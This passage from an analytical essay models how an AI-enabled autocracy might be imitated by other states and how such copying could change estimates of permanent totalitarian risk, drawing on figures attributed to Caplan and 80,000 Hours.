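The two premises matter equally here, since each can change the exemplar's effect by a factor of four, but one is easier to study. Researchers can measure who has chips and engineers. They can't tell whether the example was weak or strong by counting adopters, because the count would be the same either way and they would have no world without the exemplar to compare it with.

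Even in the top row, the chance that at least one state adopts the regime is 64%, if the states decide independently. Without the example, the chance would be 56% if the example's influence was weak and 18% if it was strong. A single imitator would therefore be poor evidence of contagion unless we already knew that AI alone would lead few rulers to adopt the regime.

The states' ability to build the system would probably be correlated, because the same chip embargo or free model would affect all of them. If there were a 50% chance that all twenty could build it and a 50% chance that none could, the expected number of adopters would still be 2.5, but the actual number would be either about five or zero.

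Backlash could make the exemplar's effect negative. Suppose the exemplar alarmed people enough to reduce the chance that nothing stops a ruler from 50% to 30%. In the middle row, the expected number of adopters with the exemplar would drop from 2.5 to 1.5. A weak exemplar would then prevent half an autocracy on average, and a strong one would add one instead of two.

Export would add to these numbers. If a strong exemplar also sold its tools, raising the chance that others could build the system from 20% to 50%, the expected number of adopters would be 2.5, compared with 1 if it sold nothing and 0.2 if there were no exemplar.

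Finally, only some of the adopters would have been democracies. If all twenty states were equally likely to adopt the regime, 40% of the adopters would be former democracies, so a strong example in the middle row would reduce the number of democracies by 0.8 on average. The real share would probably be lower, because democracies have more ways to stop a ruler.

### What copying would add to long-term risk

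Several rival AI autocracies would not be a single world regime, but they could make a permanent one more likely if fewer free countries remained to serve as a comparison, take in refugees and oppose them.

Comparison matters most in Caplan's succession dilemma, which depends on potential successors seeing freer countries. Caplan has since been more sceptical about the danger foreign contact poses to such regimes. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, a commentary on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he writes that leaders' paranoia explains a ban on meeting foreigners better than any serious danger to the system does. The two views are compatible if contact matters for the dictator's few potential successors but not for ordinary citizens.

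AI could make comparison with free countries less important. If an AI system went on pursuing a dead dictator's goals, there would be no successor who could be influenced by the prosperity of other countries. Free neighbours would then do less to soften the regime, and their disappearance would have less effect on how long it lasted.

The argument about refuge comes from critics of world government. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that people harmed by such a government could not "vote with their feet". If there were twenty AI autocracies instead, people could in principle leave one for another. But countries often admit foreigners because they need workers, and a state with an AI workforce might need very few.

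Opposition can also come from other autocracies. The Soviet Union did much of the fighting that destroyed Nazi Germany, and communist Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Rival AI autocracies might keep any one of them from dominating the world, but their rivalry would be dangerous in other ways. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) warns that an arms race would divert attention and resources from other catastrophic risks. It also says that AI surveillance makes a lasting, global, repressive autocracy more likely.

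In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease and 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world state.

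Caplan's estimate does not account for imitation, because it depends on the number of countries, and copying an AI autocracy changes only how many of them are free. Taken literally, it would put the risk at only 0.1% even in a world of two hundred AI autocracies. His theory suggests the risk would be higher, because the dilemma over succession would disappear along with the free countries. In *What the Future Holds*, he describes world government as the great political danger, so he would presumably be wary of a powerful global body set up to stop AI autocracy from spreading. 80,000 Hours shares some of this worry but thinks the world may need institutions with strong enforcement powers.

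Stephen Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours gives a rough estimate for the next century or so:

25% (technology makes entrenchment possible) × 25% (someone tries) × 5% (they succeed) ≈ 0.3%

If that risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3%, not far from Caplan's 5%, but the two figures measure different things because Clare's does not require a world government. Clare is also very uncertain about all three inputs. Hadshar's newer profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours covers more ways that AI could help a few people take control, and it ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world.

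Clare's calculation doesn't include imitation either. The profile does describe a scenario in which a single large country falls under permanent totalitarian rule, perhaps with copied technology. But the 5% is the chance of both gaining a decisive advantage over rivals and becoming entrenched, and a regime that only wanted to control its own people might not need such an advantage. The estimate therefore seems to leave out much of the scenario where copying would matter most.

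Imitation could raise or lower Clare's estimate. Suppose a successful example raised the chance that someone tries from 25% to 35% (this change and those that follow are invented for illustration). If the chance of success also rose from 5% to 6%, because fewer free countries were left to resist, the estimate would be about 0.5%. If the chance of success instead fell to 3%, because the imitators blocked each other's bids for dominance, the estimate would be about 0.26%, slightly lower than with no imitation. In the second case, many more people could still spend their lives under AI-enabled autocracies, even though none of those regimes ever ruled the world.
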